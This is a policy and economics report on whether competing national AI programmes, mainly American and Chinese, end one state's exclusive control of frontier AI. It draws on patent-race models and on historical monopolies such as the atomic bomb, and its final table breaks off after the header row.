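# Do Competing National AI Programmes End One State's Exclusive Control of Frontier AI?

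## What exclusive control is and how a rival programme can end it

A state has exclusive control of a technology when it alone can build it, or when it alone can decide who builds or uses it. The United States had such control of the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. Governments and researchers now ask whether one state could control advanced artificial intelligence in the same way, and whether a competing national programme would prevent it. A national programme here means a state's effort to have such systems under its own jurisdiction, whether the government runs the work or private firms do it with government support and under government rules.

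Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American developer OpenAI, describes them as systems that plan, reason and coordinate, and distinguishes them from narrow tools such as image recognition. Training and running them takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to power them. Most leading American developers keep a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, also called parameters) on servers they control, and sell access. A model whose weights are published is called open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it without asking the developer.

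Frontier AI may lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. According to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, most definitions of AGI share the idea of a system that does a general range of valuable tasks at least as well as a person, with some autonomy. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use "superintelligence" for AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work.

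### Building, access and inputs

"Control" here covers three things: the ability to build a frontier system, the power to decide who uses it, and possession of the inputs others need to build their own. A state can lose one of these and keep another, and the United States in 2026 is an example.

One part of exclusive control is being the only state able to build frontier AI. In July 2026 the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. British and American government testers tried it on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to get through. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) rightly conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that this capability is no longer limited to a small set of closed models, a change the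 United States cannot reverse by passing a law.

Another form of control is power over who can use a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July, after the department relented. For those weeks one government decided who in the world could use the two models. The US government had no such power over Kimi K3, which came out a fortnight later. CEPA, a Washington think tank,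 lists as one attraction of open models that no country can suddenly ban their use. Beijing could still stop its firms from publishing the next generation, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, though it could hardly recall weights that people have already downloaded.

On paper, the United States has tightened its control over the inputs to frontier AI. It already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, and in November 2026 it also targeted rented computing power. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, said its new rule was meant to stop customers from getting round the shipment limits by using data centres in third countries. Under the rule, exporters need a licence for advanced chips that go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. They also need one for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia,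 Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

So the United States has lost the sole ability to build models at Kimi K3's level, but it still decides by law who may buy or rent the best American chips. How much this legal power matters is debatable. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns against treating chips as a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their algorithms, enforcement has gaps and a grey market is growing. A licence requirement shows that the United States has legal authority over the chips, but not that they stay where it wants them.

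### A frontier that moves

Whether a state has exclusive control of frontier AI depends on whether "frontier AI" means the best system at the time or a particular capability, because the frontier keeps moving. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead of its nearest follower and both advance at the same pace. If the leader reaches a capability in January, the follower reaches it in August, by which time the leader has something newer. The leader can therefore be the only state with the world's best system for decades, even though it never holds any particular capability alone for more than seven months.

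The useful measure is the exclusive period, the time between one state reaching a capability and a second state reaching it without the first one's consent. Späth (2026) says in *The Great AI Game* that open models have consistently caught up with the frontier within months, so seven months is at least a reasonable working estimate.

The tests of Kimi K3 caught two capabilities at different points in this cycle. Crossing the simulated network had stopped being exclusive. Writing a complete working exploit for a modern browser engine had not: the strongest closed models managed it on an average of 20 out of 41 recent vulnerabilities, and Kimi K3 on none. (The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to see what they could do at most, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results.)

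Whether a seven-month lead matters depends on what the leader can do with it. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI that speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold. If one state had such a system seven months before its rival, then by the time the rival switched its own on, the leader would have done 70 months of research at the old pace and the rival seven. The leader would be 63 months ahead, more than five years, in a field on which the safety of nuclear missile submarines depends.

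That arithmetic favours the leader because it assumes that laboratories and navies can absorb results as fast as the machine produces them. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well institutions assimilate it. If the leader's forces need two years to adopt a new tool and the follower's need one, a follower that starts seven months late still puts the tool into service first, in month 19 rather than month 24.

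How much a short lead matters also depends on whether capability grows smoothly or in jumps. If growth is smooth, a state that is seven months behind is slightly worse at everything. Katzke and Futerman argue that other states could then keep rough military parity through their own projects, and that a short lead becomes decisive only if superintelligence brings a sudden leap in military power large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AGI could defeat the deterrent of a nuclear power that had prepared its forces well.

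### What the rival changes

A state may lose exclusive control after a rival starts a programme, but for other reasons. The rival programme caused the loss only if the technology would have stayed with one state had the programme never existed. If the technology would have spread anyway, the programme at most made it spread sooner.

Encryption fails this test. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but by 2000 it had largely given up. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the failure to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry, and their account does not mention a rival government's programme. Something similar had happened earlier in Britain, where the signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, until outside researchers described the same idea in the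 open literature.

Satellite navigation passes the test. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and after that it could still deny the service in a crisis. Satellites can't be copied like a file, so other states had to build their own systems to stop depending on the American one. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia restored GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. However, Woodward and Rogoyski think that the mere possibility of denial drove both allies and rivals to build. If they are right, exclusive control helped create the programmes that ended it, and "the same world, but without the rival" is harder to imagine than it sounds.

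Frontier AI resembles both cases. Its methods spread as encryption did, and American companies such as Meta pioneered the release of open weights, so some of the technology would have left the country without any Chinese effort. Training a new frontier system is more like launching satellites, because it takes hardware on a scale that few states can assemble. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power that developers use for frontier systems. A rival programme may therefore do little to spread published models beyond the United States, but it probably does a lot to spread the ability to build the next one.

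Leaks need separate treatment because they can happen without a rival programme. An employee can disclose what they know, a thief can copy a file, and a customer can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. The effect of a leak depends on whether the recipient has a data centre and experienced researchers. Kimi K3's weights, at one byte per parameter, would fill 2.8 terabytes, several times the memory of any single AI chip, so a recipient without a data centre could do little with them. A recipient with a data centre but no experienced researchers can run the model but will struggle to improve it, and the copy will be out of date in a few months. Only a state with both can use the leak to keep up with the frontier.

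*Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 paper, models AI competition between two countries. In the model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the passage of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

Such worries may have contributed to the June order. Tech Policy Press relays a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might reverse-engineer or distill it. The report is weak evidence that a leak happened, because it rests on a single source and the government has not published its letter to Anthropic. It does fit the general point that officials have far more reason to fear a leak when the suspected recipient has its own laboratories and chips.

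### Who competes, and what a government holds

The main competitors are firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. The Chinese firms work with state backing and under state rules. Smaller programmes exist elsewhere, but Späth argues that no state besides the United States and China can realistically secure every layer of the technology for itself, so the others choose among forms of what he calls managed dependency. A programme that runs on someone else's chips can make its owner less exposed to a cut-off, but it is poorly placed to end the leader's exclusive control unless the supplier allows it.

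Private firms own the American models, so the US government has only legal authority over them, which gives it much less control than possession would. It can forbid, license and threaten, but it does not routinely hold the weights on its own machines, and it does not direct the research. The June order showed that this authority is far-reaching but imprecise, because in shutting out foreigners the government also cut off every American customer.

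Elsewhere the US government has had to ask AI companies to cooperate. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give them access to a model for up to 30 days, and Compliance Week describes that framework as voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord the heads of the leading firms signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has since vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate, a threat that an owner would not need to make.

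The line between state authority and ownership may move. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the US government now holds equity, and sees these stakes as bids for control. For now, the United States "controls" a frontier model if it can lawfully stop an American firm from sharing it, the firm complies, and nobody has taken a copy.

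### Racing and restraint as a game

Whether a second state starts a programme depends partly on what it expects the first to do. Game theory is the standard tool for analysing such choices. In a simple example, the players are two states, A and B, and each either races to build the technology or restrains itself. The payoffs are numbers that rank how good each outcome is for each player, with A's number first in every cell.

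| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the most, given what the other does. If B restrains, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is therefore A's best response in both cases, and the same is true for B. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, and the only one here is for both to race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each gets 1 when both race but would get 10 if both restrained. The payoff of 12 comes from exclusive control, which neither side gets because the other is racing too.

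Now change one number. Let racing alone pay 2 instead of 12, for A and B alike, and leave everything else as it was. If B restrains, A now does better to restrain as well (10 against 2). If B races, A still does better to race (1 against 0). There are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both players prefer restraint. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it is the right model of a race to superintelligence. Even the winner, they argue, would have run a serious risk of war, of losing control of the system, and of handing a few people at home the means to end democratic government. (The table in their paper prints the two unequal cells the other way round, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side did. The numbers here follow their text.)

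In a trust dilemma, each side's best choice depends on the probability, p, that it thinks the other will hold back. Restraint gives A an expected 10p, and racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better once p exceeds one in nine, about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman infer that far from perfect checks on a rival could still sustain an agreement. The inference is sound, but it depends heavily on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. If that payoff were only 3, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but A would need to be more than 50 per cent confident before holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for A however confident it is, since racing gives an expected 1 + 11p and restraint gives 10p.

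The disagreement is thus mostly about a single cell, the payoff to a state that races while its rival restrains itself. Someone who thinks that developers can keep a superintelligence under control, and that the winner's rivals would not go to war over it, will put a 12 there, while someone who doubts either will put a much lower number. The model also treats each state as a single player, which overstates governments' control over their firms. A government can choose restraint only if it can make its own firms restrain themselves, and so far the United States has only a voluntary accord and an export-control law that Congress passed in 2018 to do that.

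## How long the first programme stays alone when rivals work independently

When two states race to develop an AI capability, the first to succeed is alone until the other catches up. This section considers how long that period lasts for one fixed capability, rather than a moving frontier, assuming that each state relies on its own researchers and learns nothing from the other. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s as a race between firms for a patent.

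### A race at a constant rate

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that a firm's research has the same chance of succeeding on any given day, however long the firm has been working. If the success rate is r a year, the chance that the firm has not succeeded after t years is e^(−rt), and the average wait is 1/r, or five years at r = 0.2. At that rate, a firm that has already worked for four years without success must still wait five more on average.

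With n programmes at rate r, successes arrive at a combined rate of nr, so the first one comes after 1/(nr) years on average. The other n − 1 programmes are then exactly where they were on the first day. If they carry on, the next success comes 1/((n − 1)r) years later on average, and this is the exclusive period. The chance that it lasts at least t years is e^(−(n − 1)rt). Loury was interested in the first success, but the rest follows from the same assumption. At r = 0.2, an illustrative figure and not an estimate for AI, the results are:

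| Rivals | Average wait for the first success | Average exclusive period | Chance that it lasts two years | One state's expected time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 67% | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 1.67 years | 2.5 years | 45% | 0.83 years |
| 4 | 1 year | 1.25 years | 20% | 0.25 years |

The last column gives a state's expected time alone, which is the average exclusive period multiplied by the state's chance of being first (1/n when all n programmes are equal). Extra rivals reduce both. Going from one rival to four cuts the average exclusive period to a quarter and the state's chance of being first from 1/2 to 1/5, so its expected time alone falls to a tenth.

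The length of the exclusive period also varies widely around these averages. With one rival, half of all exclusive periods end within three and a half years, but a few very long ones pull the average up to five. The rival has about a one in ten chance of following within six months.

Real programmes are rarely equal. If the stronger one succeeds at rate a and the weaker at rate b, the stronger is first with probability a/(a + b) and is then alone for 1/b years on average. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the stronger programme has an 80 per cent chance of being first and would then be alone for ten years on average, so its expected time alone is eight years. Doubling its own rate would raise that to 8.9 years, while halving the rival's rate would raise it to 17.8. This is because a programme's own rate affects its chance of being first but not how long it then stays alone, which depends only on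 the rival's rate. In this model, a leader that wants a long monopoly therefore gains more by slowing the rival than by speeding itself up.

When rivals work independently, the first state always loses exclusive control, because a rival that keeps working at a constant rate, however low, eventually succeeds. The rival programme is the only cause of this loss, since without it the first state would keep the technology to itself forever.

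Each programme's rate of success may depend on how many states compete. In Loury's model, each firm makes a single payment at the start that sets its rate. When more firms enter, each has a smaller chance of winning and spends less, but the first success still comes sooner. The exclusive period also gets shorter. With n firms, the losers' combined rate is (n − 1)/n of the total rate, and both that fraction and the total rise with n.

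Lee and Wilde reworked the model in 1980 so that firms pay a running cost that stops once somebody wins. This reversed Loury's result about individual spending, so that each firm works harder the more rivals it has. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, considers the running cost more realistic, since a beaten firm can stop spending. In her model, firms can also change pace. Every unit of knowledge has the same chance of bringing success, and firms gather knowledge faster as the date at which they would abandon the project approaches. The constant rate is therefore a simplification even within this family of models.

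### What rivals learn from the first success

The first success may raise the rivals' rate even if no technical knowledge leaks. Rivals then know that success is possible, and can drop some dead ends and get more money from their treasuries. If this doubles their rate to 0.4, the average exclusive period falls to 2.5 years with one rival, 1.25 years with two and 7.5 months with four. The chance that it lasts at least two years drops to 45, 20 and 4 per cent respectively.

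Doubling can come from a change of belief alone. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model two firms working on a first stage that is solvable either for both or for neither, and neither firm knows which. Suppose they think the odds are even, and that each firm's success rate would be 0.4 a year if the stage is solvable. Each then begins with an expected rate of 0.2. When one firm announces a success, the other learns that the stage is solvable, and its expected rate doubles to 0.4. If neither firm has succeeded after two and a half years, their confidence that the stage is solvable will have dropped from 50 per cent to 12.

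Progress is correlated in this example because both firms are working on the same problem and it is equally hard for both. Such correlation can lengthen the exclusive period. Suppose everyone knows that the problem is solvable but not whether the rate is 0.1 or 0.3, and the two are equally likely. With one rival, the exclusive period then averages ten years if the problem is hard and 3.3 if it is easy, or 6.7 overall, compared with five years for a known rate of 0.2. The timing of the first success also helps show how hard the problem is. If it comes almost at once, the problem is probably easy and the expected exclusive period is five years, but if it takes five years, the problem is probably hard and the expected period is about eight years.

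Programmes may also depend on the same outside events, such as a published idea that both need. If half of each state's rate of 0.2 comes from events that bring success to both at once, one race in three ends in a tie, with no exclusive period. In the other two, the loser needs another five years on average, so the average exclusive period across all races is 3.3 years. This kind of correlation is probably the more important one for AI, since developers everywhere read much of the same research.

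A leader can have a reason to hide its progress. In Song and Zhao's equilibrium, a firm that solves the first stage early announces it, a firm that solves it later hides it, and a firm that has still not solved it after a certain time gives up. The late solver hides its success because the other firm is by then close to quitting. Song and Zhao contrast this with an earlier model by Choi, which assumes that firms cannot hide a success. In that model, one firm's success always helps the other by showing that the problem is not too hard.

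States have even less reason to announce a breakthrough early than the firms Song and Zhao describe. Those firms announce early to claim a reward for the first stage, and governments receive no such reward. But a government that wants to deter or impress others has to show them some of what it has achieved, and rivals then learn that it is possible.

### When the follower gives up

All the averages in the table assume that the rivals keep going. Suppose instead that each rival succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year and abandons its programme at a rate of 0.1 a year. A single rival has a one in three chance of quitting before it succeeds, which would leave the leader alone for good. If there are two rivals and they decide separately, the chance that both quit before succeeding is one in nine. With four, it is about one in eighty.

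If the success rate is constant, nobody is ever behind, so being behind cannot explain why a rival would quit. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) say in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest is not really a race. When they let a firm's chance of success grow with its experience, they found that a tiny head start can be enough to make the follower quit.

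Suppose research would be profitable for one firm alone, but not for two that both stay to the end. Both lose money at first and hope to earn it back once they are experienced. The firm that started a week earlier will be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing profitable even against a competitor. From then on it will stay, and the follower will leave because it would still make a loss. Both firms can foresee this on the first day, so the follower never starts, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

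Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, got a similar result for two players racing to a finishing line. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects its behaviour in the first stage at most. Who wins depends partly on how much each player values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future and how efficiently it makes progress. On this view, a state that starts slightly late could still stay in the race while its rival drops out, if it values the prize enough.

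This result holds only if the prize is too small to make research worthwhile against a rival that never quits. If the prize is larger, both firms stay in despite the head start. A government that thinks AGI will decide its security will probably value it very highly, so the condition probably doesn't hold for the states that matter most. It may well hold for a middle power that could afford a frontier programme but expects to come third.

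Fudenberg and colleagues also show how a follower can stay in a race that has room for only one firm, if firms see each other's progress after a delay. In one of their models, a firm can advance one step in each period at a low cost, or two steps at more than double the cost, and it sees its rival's move only when the period is over. A follower two steps behind quits, but a follower one step behind sometimes advances two steps, because the leader may be advancing only one.

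In an invented example, the prize is worth 10, one step costs 1 and a sprint of two steps costs 3. The leader has one step to go and the follower two, and a coin toss decides if they finish together. If the leader always took the single step, the follower would sprint, spending 3 for an even chance of 10. If the leader always sprinted, the follower could not catch it and would quit, and the leader's extra spending would then be wasted. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random. The leader sprints 40 per cent of the time, the follower quits 60 per cent of the time, and the follower wins the prize in 12 per cent of cases. On average, the leader earns 7 and the follower nothing.

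Halving the delay halves how far behind the follower can be and still stay in the race. As the delay approaches zero, any lead makes the follower quit. In this model, better intelligence about a rival's programme would therefore make small leads more decisive, because the leader can always respond to a sprint in time. Secrecy can also help the leader. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, and a longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

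Luck also keeps followers going. If a project has stages and each takes an unpredictable time, a firm that falls behind early may still finish the project first. Suppose a project has two stages, each with a success rate of 0.2 a year, and the leader has finished one of them. The follower still wins one race in four, by completing both stages before the leader completes its second. When the leader wins, the follower is still on its first stage two times out of three. Across all the races it wins, the leader stays alone for 8.3 years on average, compared with five if both had been on the last stage together.

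A follower that stays in the race may work less hard than the leader. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which technical progress is uncertain and competitors respond to each other. In this model, the leader makes the greater effort, and efforts rise as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same in a two-stage race between two firms. If falling behind halves a rival's rate to 0.1 per year, and the rate stays there after it loses, the average exclusive period doubles to ten years.

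Competition can even reduce the chance that anyone succeeds. Song and Zhao find that when the first stage is probably solvable but research is expensive, a single firm is more likely to finish the project than two competing firms are, because each competitor worries about falling behind and gives up sooner than it would alone.

### No patent binds a state

Patent-race models mostly stop at the first success because patent law determines what happens next. Reinganum considers two cases. Under perfect patent protection, the innovator has no competitors once it succeeds, so its exclusive period lasts as long as the patent. Under imperfect protection, rivals copy the invention immediately and at no cost, so there is no exclusive period, though each rival gets a smaller reward than the innovator.

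Neither case fits two states. A patent is a national right, and no court can use one to make a foreign government close its laboratories. An inventor also has to publish the invention to get a patent, which a government is unlikely to want to do with a military secret. Copying a frontier system is not free or immediate either. The constant-rate formula gives the time the first programme stays alone while the second is still working. It suits states better than the firms economists built the model for, because a firm stops once a rival has taken the prize, while a state may have good reason to carry on.

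Coming second is worth more to a state than to a firm in a patent race. A firm that invents a patented drug a year late has wasted its money, but a state that gets a decisive military technology a year late has ended its rival's monopoly on it, which may be most of what it wanted. In Reinganum's model, a larger reward for the imitator makes every firm work less hard before the first success, because firms lose less by coming second. But firms keep doing research even when innovator and imitator earn exactly the same, since a rival they relied on might never succeed.

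Some newer work does not assume a single prize. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm earns a continuing income that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The paper is mainly about a disaster that would end everyone's income, but its payoffs fit states better than a single prize does, because competition between states has no finishing line and a state that is behind is worse off every year. Fudenberg and Koh mention in a footnote that the model may also apply to nation states, such as the United States and China.

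The leading state has no patent to keep rivals out, so if it wants a monopoly it has to enforce one itself, by cutting off rivals' supplies, threatening them or paying them to stop. Otherwise, how long it stays alone depends on whether its rivals carry on and how hard they work.

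## How long earlier national monopolies lasted

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years and six weeks, from a test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to a Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Historians can trace its end in unusual detail because both governments have since opened many of their files.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet programme was small when the monopoly began, although Soviet physicists had done outstanding work before the war. As the historian David Holloway recounts in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), two of them calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need a critical mass of about ten kilograms. The work stopped when Germany invaded that June. A summary of Britain's secret study of the bomb reached Moscow in the autumn, but nobody acted on it, partly because the police chief, Lavrentii Beria, suspected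 disinformation. In May 1945 the project's leaders still asked for only 400 more people for their main laboratory.

After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts the bomb's feasibility among the most important secrets, because until governments knew a bomb was feasible, they could not tell whether the money would be wasted. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. In the patent-race example, news of a rival's success doubled a programme's rate of progress. Hiroshima had a larger effect, turning a Soviet project of at most about a thousand people into the first priority of a devastated country.

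Knowing that an atomic bomb would work made the Soviet Union willing to pay for one, but it still needed about four years from full commitment to its first test. The United States had needed three and a half years, and no country has been faster, according to Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*.

A shortage of uranium was one reason. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project (the American wartime programme), had secured 97 per cent of the world's known supply. The best ore under American control was at least 50 per cent uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2 per cent. But uranium had seemed rare mainly because few people had looked for it. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in their zone of Germany. They had also found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, thought this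 alone had saved a year in building the first reactor.

### What the Americans expected

American officials needed to know how long their nuclear monopoly would last, and they received many estimates. Gordin has collected several, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) gives the CIA's.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 1952–55, at a peacetime pace |
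| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The CIA repeated its estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet atomic bomb five days before the Soviet Union tested one. According to Burr (2009), it did so again three weeks after the test, when American scientists were already analysing the fallout.

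People with more access to secret information tended to predict later dates for the first Soviet bomb. Groves knew how hard it had been to build the factories, and the industrialists who had built them agreed with him. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Rafferty of Union Carbide testified that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant for separating uranium by gaseous diffusion. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which is made in reactors and doesn't require such a plant. Gordin thinks Groves understood the obstacles but underestimated Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to put the bomb first.

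The CIA kept to its figures for Soviet uranium after better evidence arrived. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity and quantity could only be for making uranium metal, and it was enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. But prewar geological surveys put Soviet uranium reserves at 2,200 tons, which would have run out in about three years at that rate. The analysts assumed that the Western hold on uranium was working, so they trusted the surveys over the contrary evidence of the calcium and concluded that the Soviet atomic programme was going badly.

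### What the spies contributed

Ord reports the usual estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's history of the Soviet project, the Soviets would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. On either estimate, the American monopoly would have lasted roughly five to seven years instead of four.

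The most useful secrets helped Soviet physicists correct their mistakes. They had considered only reactors in which uranium is mixed evenly with the material that slows neutrons. In 1940 they worked out that such a reactor needs enriched uranium, which they could not make. In March 1943 a spy, possibly Klaus Fuchs, revealed that the Americans and British were planning reactors that ran on natural uranium. The Soviets then tried other layouts and almost at once found that lumps of uranium arranged in a lattice would work. Spies also told them that reactors make plutonium and that a bomb could use it.

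Some of this information would have become public anyway. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, which explained how to make plutonium but left out implosion, the technique for detonating it. The Soviets had known about plutonium since March 1943, but their programme had only about 20 scientists that year and could not do much with the knowledge. The drawings that Fuchs supplied in October 1945 probably mattered more, because they arrived as the Soviet crash programme was starting. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Beria insisted that the 1949 device be an exact copy of the American one.

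How much credit the spies deserve is still a sensitive question in Russia. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that intelligence officers rather than physicists produced the bomb. Khariton was one of those physicists and had a reputation to defend, but the development of the hydrogen bomb supports his view. Holloway says that Soviet scientists developed it independently, and they trailed the United States by less time than they had with the atomic bomb. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a thermonuclear device nine months later. Ord points out that this device got most of its power from fission, and that the first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. The American monopoly therefore lasted either nine months or three years, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb.

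Britain's experience also suggests that knowledge was not the main constraint. British scientists were ahead of the Americans in theoretical work in 1941, and some later worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with allies. The act delayed Britain, but it also removed the main alternative to a British programme. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952, three years after the first Soviet test. It had experienced scientists but could not or would not commit resources on Stalin's scale.

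### What the monopoly bought

The United States used the bomb twice within a month of the first test, and Japan surrendered. Later gains from the monopoly are harder to find. Carnegie Quarterly quotes Holloway's finding that Washington devised "no clear strategy" for using the bomb to get concessions from Moscow. The United States also had few bombs: nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and 56 in 1948. Stalin knew from Fuchs that the stockpile was small. His negotiators took a hard line to show they were not afraid, and in 1948 he blockaded Berlin. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) notes that the West was not inclined to use its advantage for risky expansion, let alone preventive war.

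The monopoly may still have restrained Stalin. Burr says that the 1949 Soviet test emboldened him to support North Korea's invasion of the South, which would mean he had been more cautious before it. But the Communists' recent victory in China's civil war could also have emboldened him, so the evidence that the monopoly restrained him is weak.

The United States stayed far ahead in usable nuclear weapons for about four years after its monopoly ended. The Soviets had only a handful at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

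### Ideas that others find for themselves

Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. Britain's monopoly on it covered only an idea, whereas the atomic monopoly also covered factories. James Ellis showed at GCHQ in 1970 that such a system was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published essentially the same method in the United States in 1977. They had no spies and did not know that GCHQ had solved the problem, which the agency admitted only in 1997. The British monopoly had lasted four years, about as long as the atomic one, although no rival government was trying to break it.

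Some ideas in nuclear physics spread even faster. Before the discovery of fission, only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction. Within about a week of hearing about fission in January 1939, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer had each thought of it independently. American scientists realised in May 1940 that plutonium should work in a bomb, German scientists in July and British scientists early in 1941. Once one step was public, keeping the next one secret gained the leader very little time.

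A whole programme is harder to reproduce than a single idea, because each team can miss a different step. Ord describes how the Germans measured graphite incorrectly, ruled it out for reactors and never found their mistake. The Americans went two years without realising that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, until the British told them. Publication did not always help. A 1940 Soviet paper gave the correct properties of graphite, but the countries that needed it apparently did not notice.

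### Weapons that are slow to copy

Exclusive control has lasted longer for some modern weapons. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. They compare Germany and China as rising powers. Britain's *Dreadnought*, a battleship armed mainly with big guns, entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship by 1909. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017, but even then Gilli and Gilli did not consider China's fighters equal to America's.

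*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) adds that China's industry lagged in jet engines and aerospace software as well as stealth, and that engine problems had plagued even an older fighter, the J-15. It argues that espionage and reverse engineering do not supply the experience of making thousands of parts work together reliably. It calls a failure rate of 0.1 per cent unacceptable in the engine of a single-engine fighter. If that means one failure in a thousand flights, a fleet of 100 aircraft each flying 200 times a year would have 20 engine failures annually. Much of the skill needed to avoid such failures is tacit, meaning that engineers learn it by practice and cannot fully write it down. The War on the Rocks article by the same writers quotes the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly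 be stolen."

The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out a weakness in the comparison. The *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, so it was easier to imitate than stealth would have been in any period. The article also names export controls and intellectual property law as barriers to imitation. If these barriers caused much of China's delay, complexity explains less of it than Gilli and Gilli think.

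Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it requires and how far armed forces must reorganise to use it. Civilian uses for the technology can reduce what the military has to spend. A state that can afford a weapon may still fail to adopt it because its officers would have to give up established roles and habits. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both money and reorganisation, and few navies have mastered them. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganisation at first, so a rich or determined state can get them without rebuilding its armed forces.

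| Technology | First to have it | Next to have it | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
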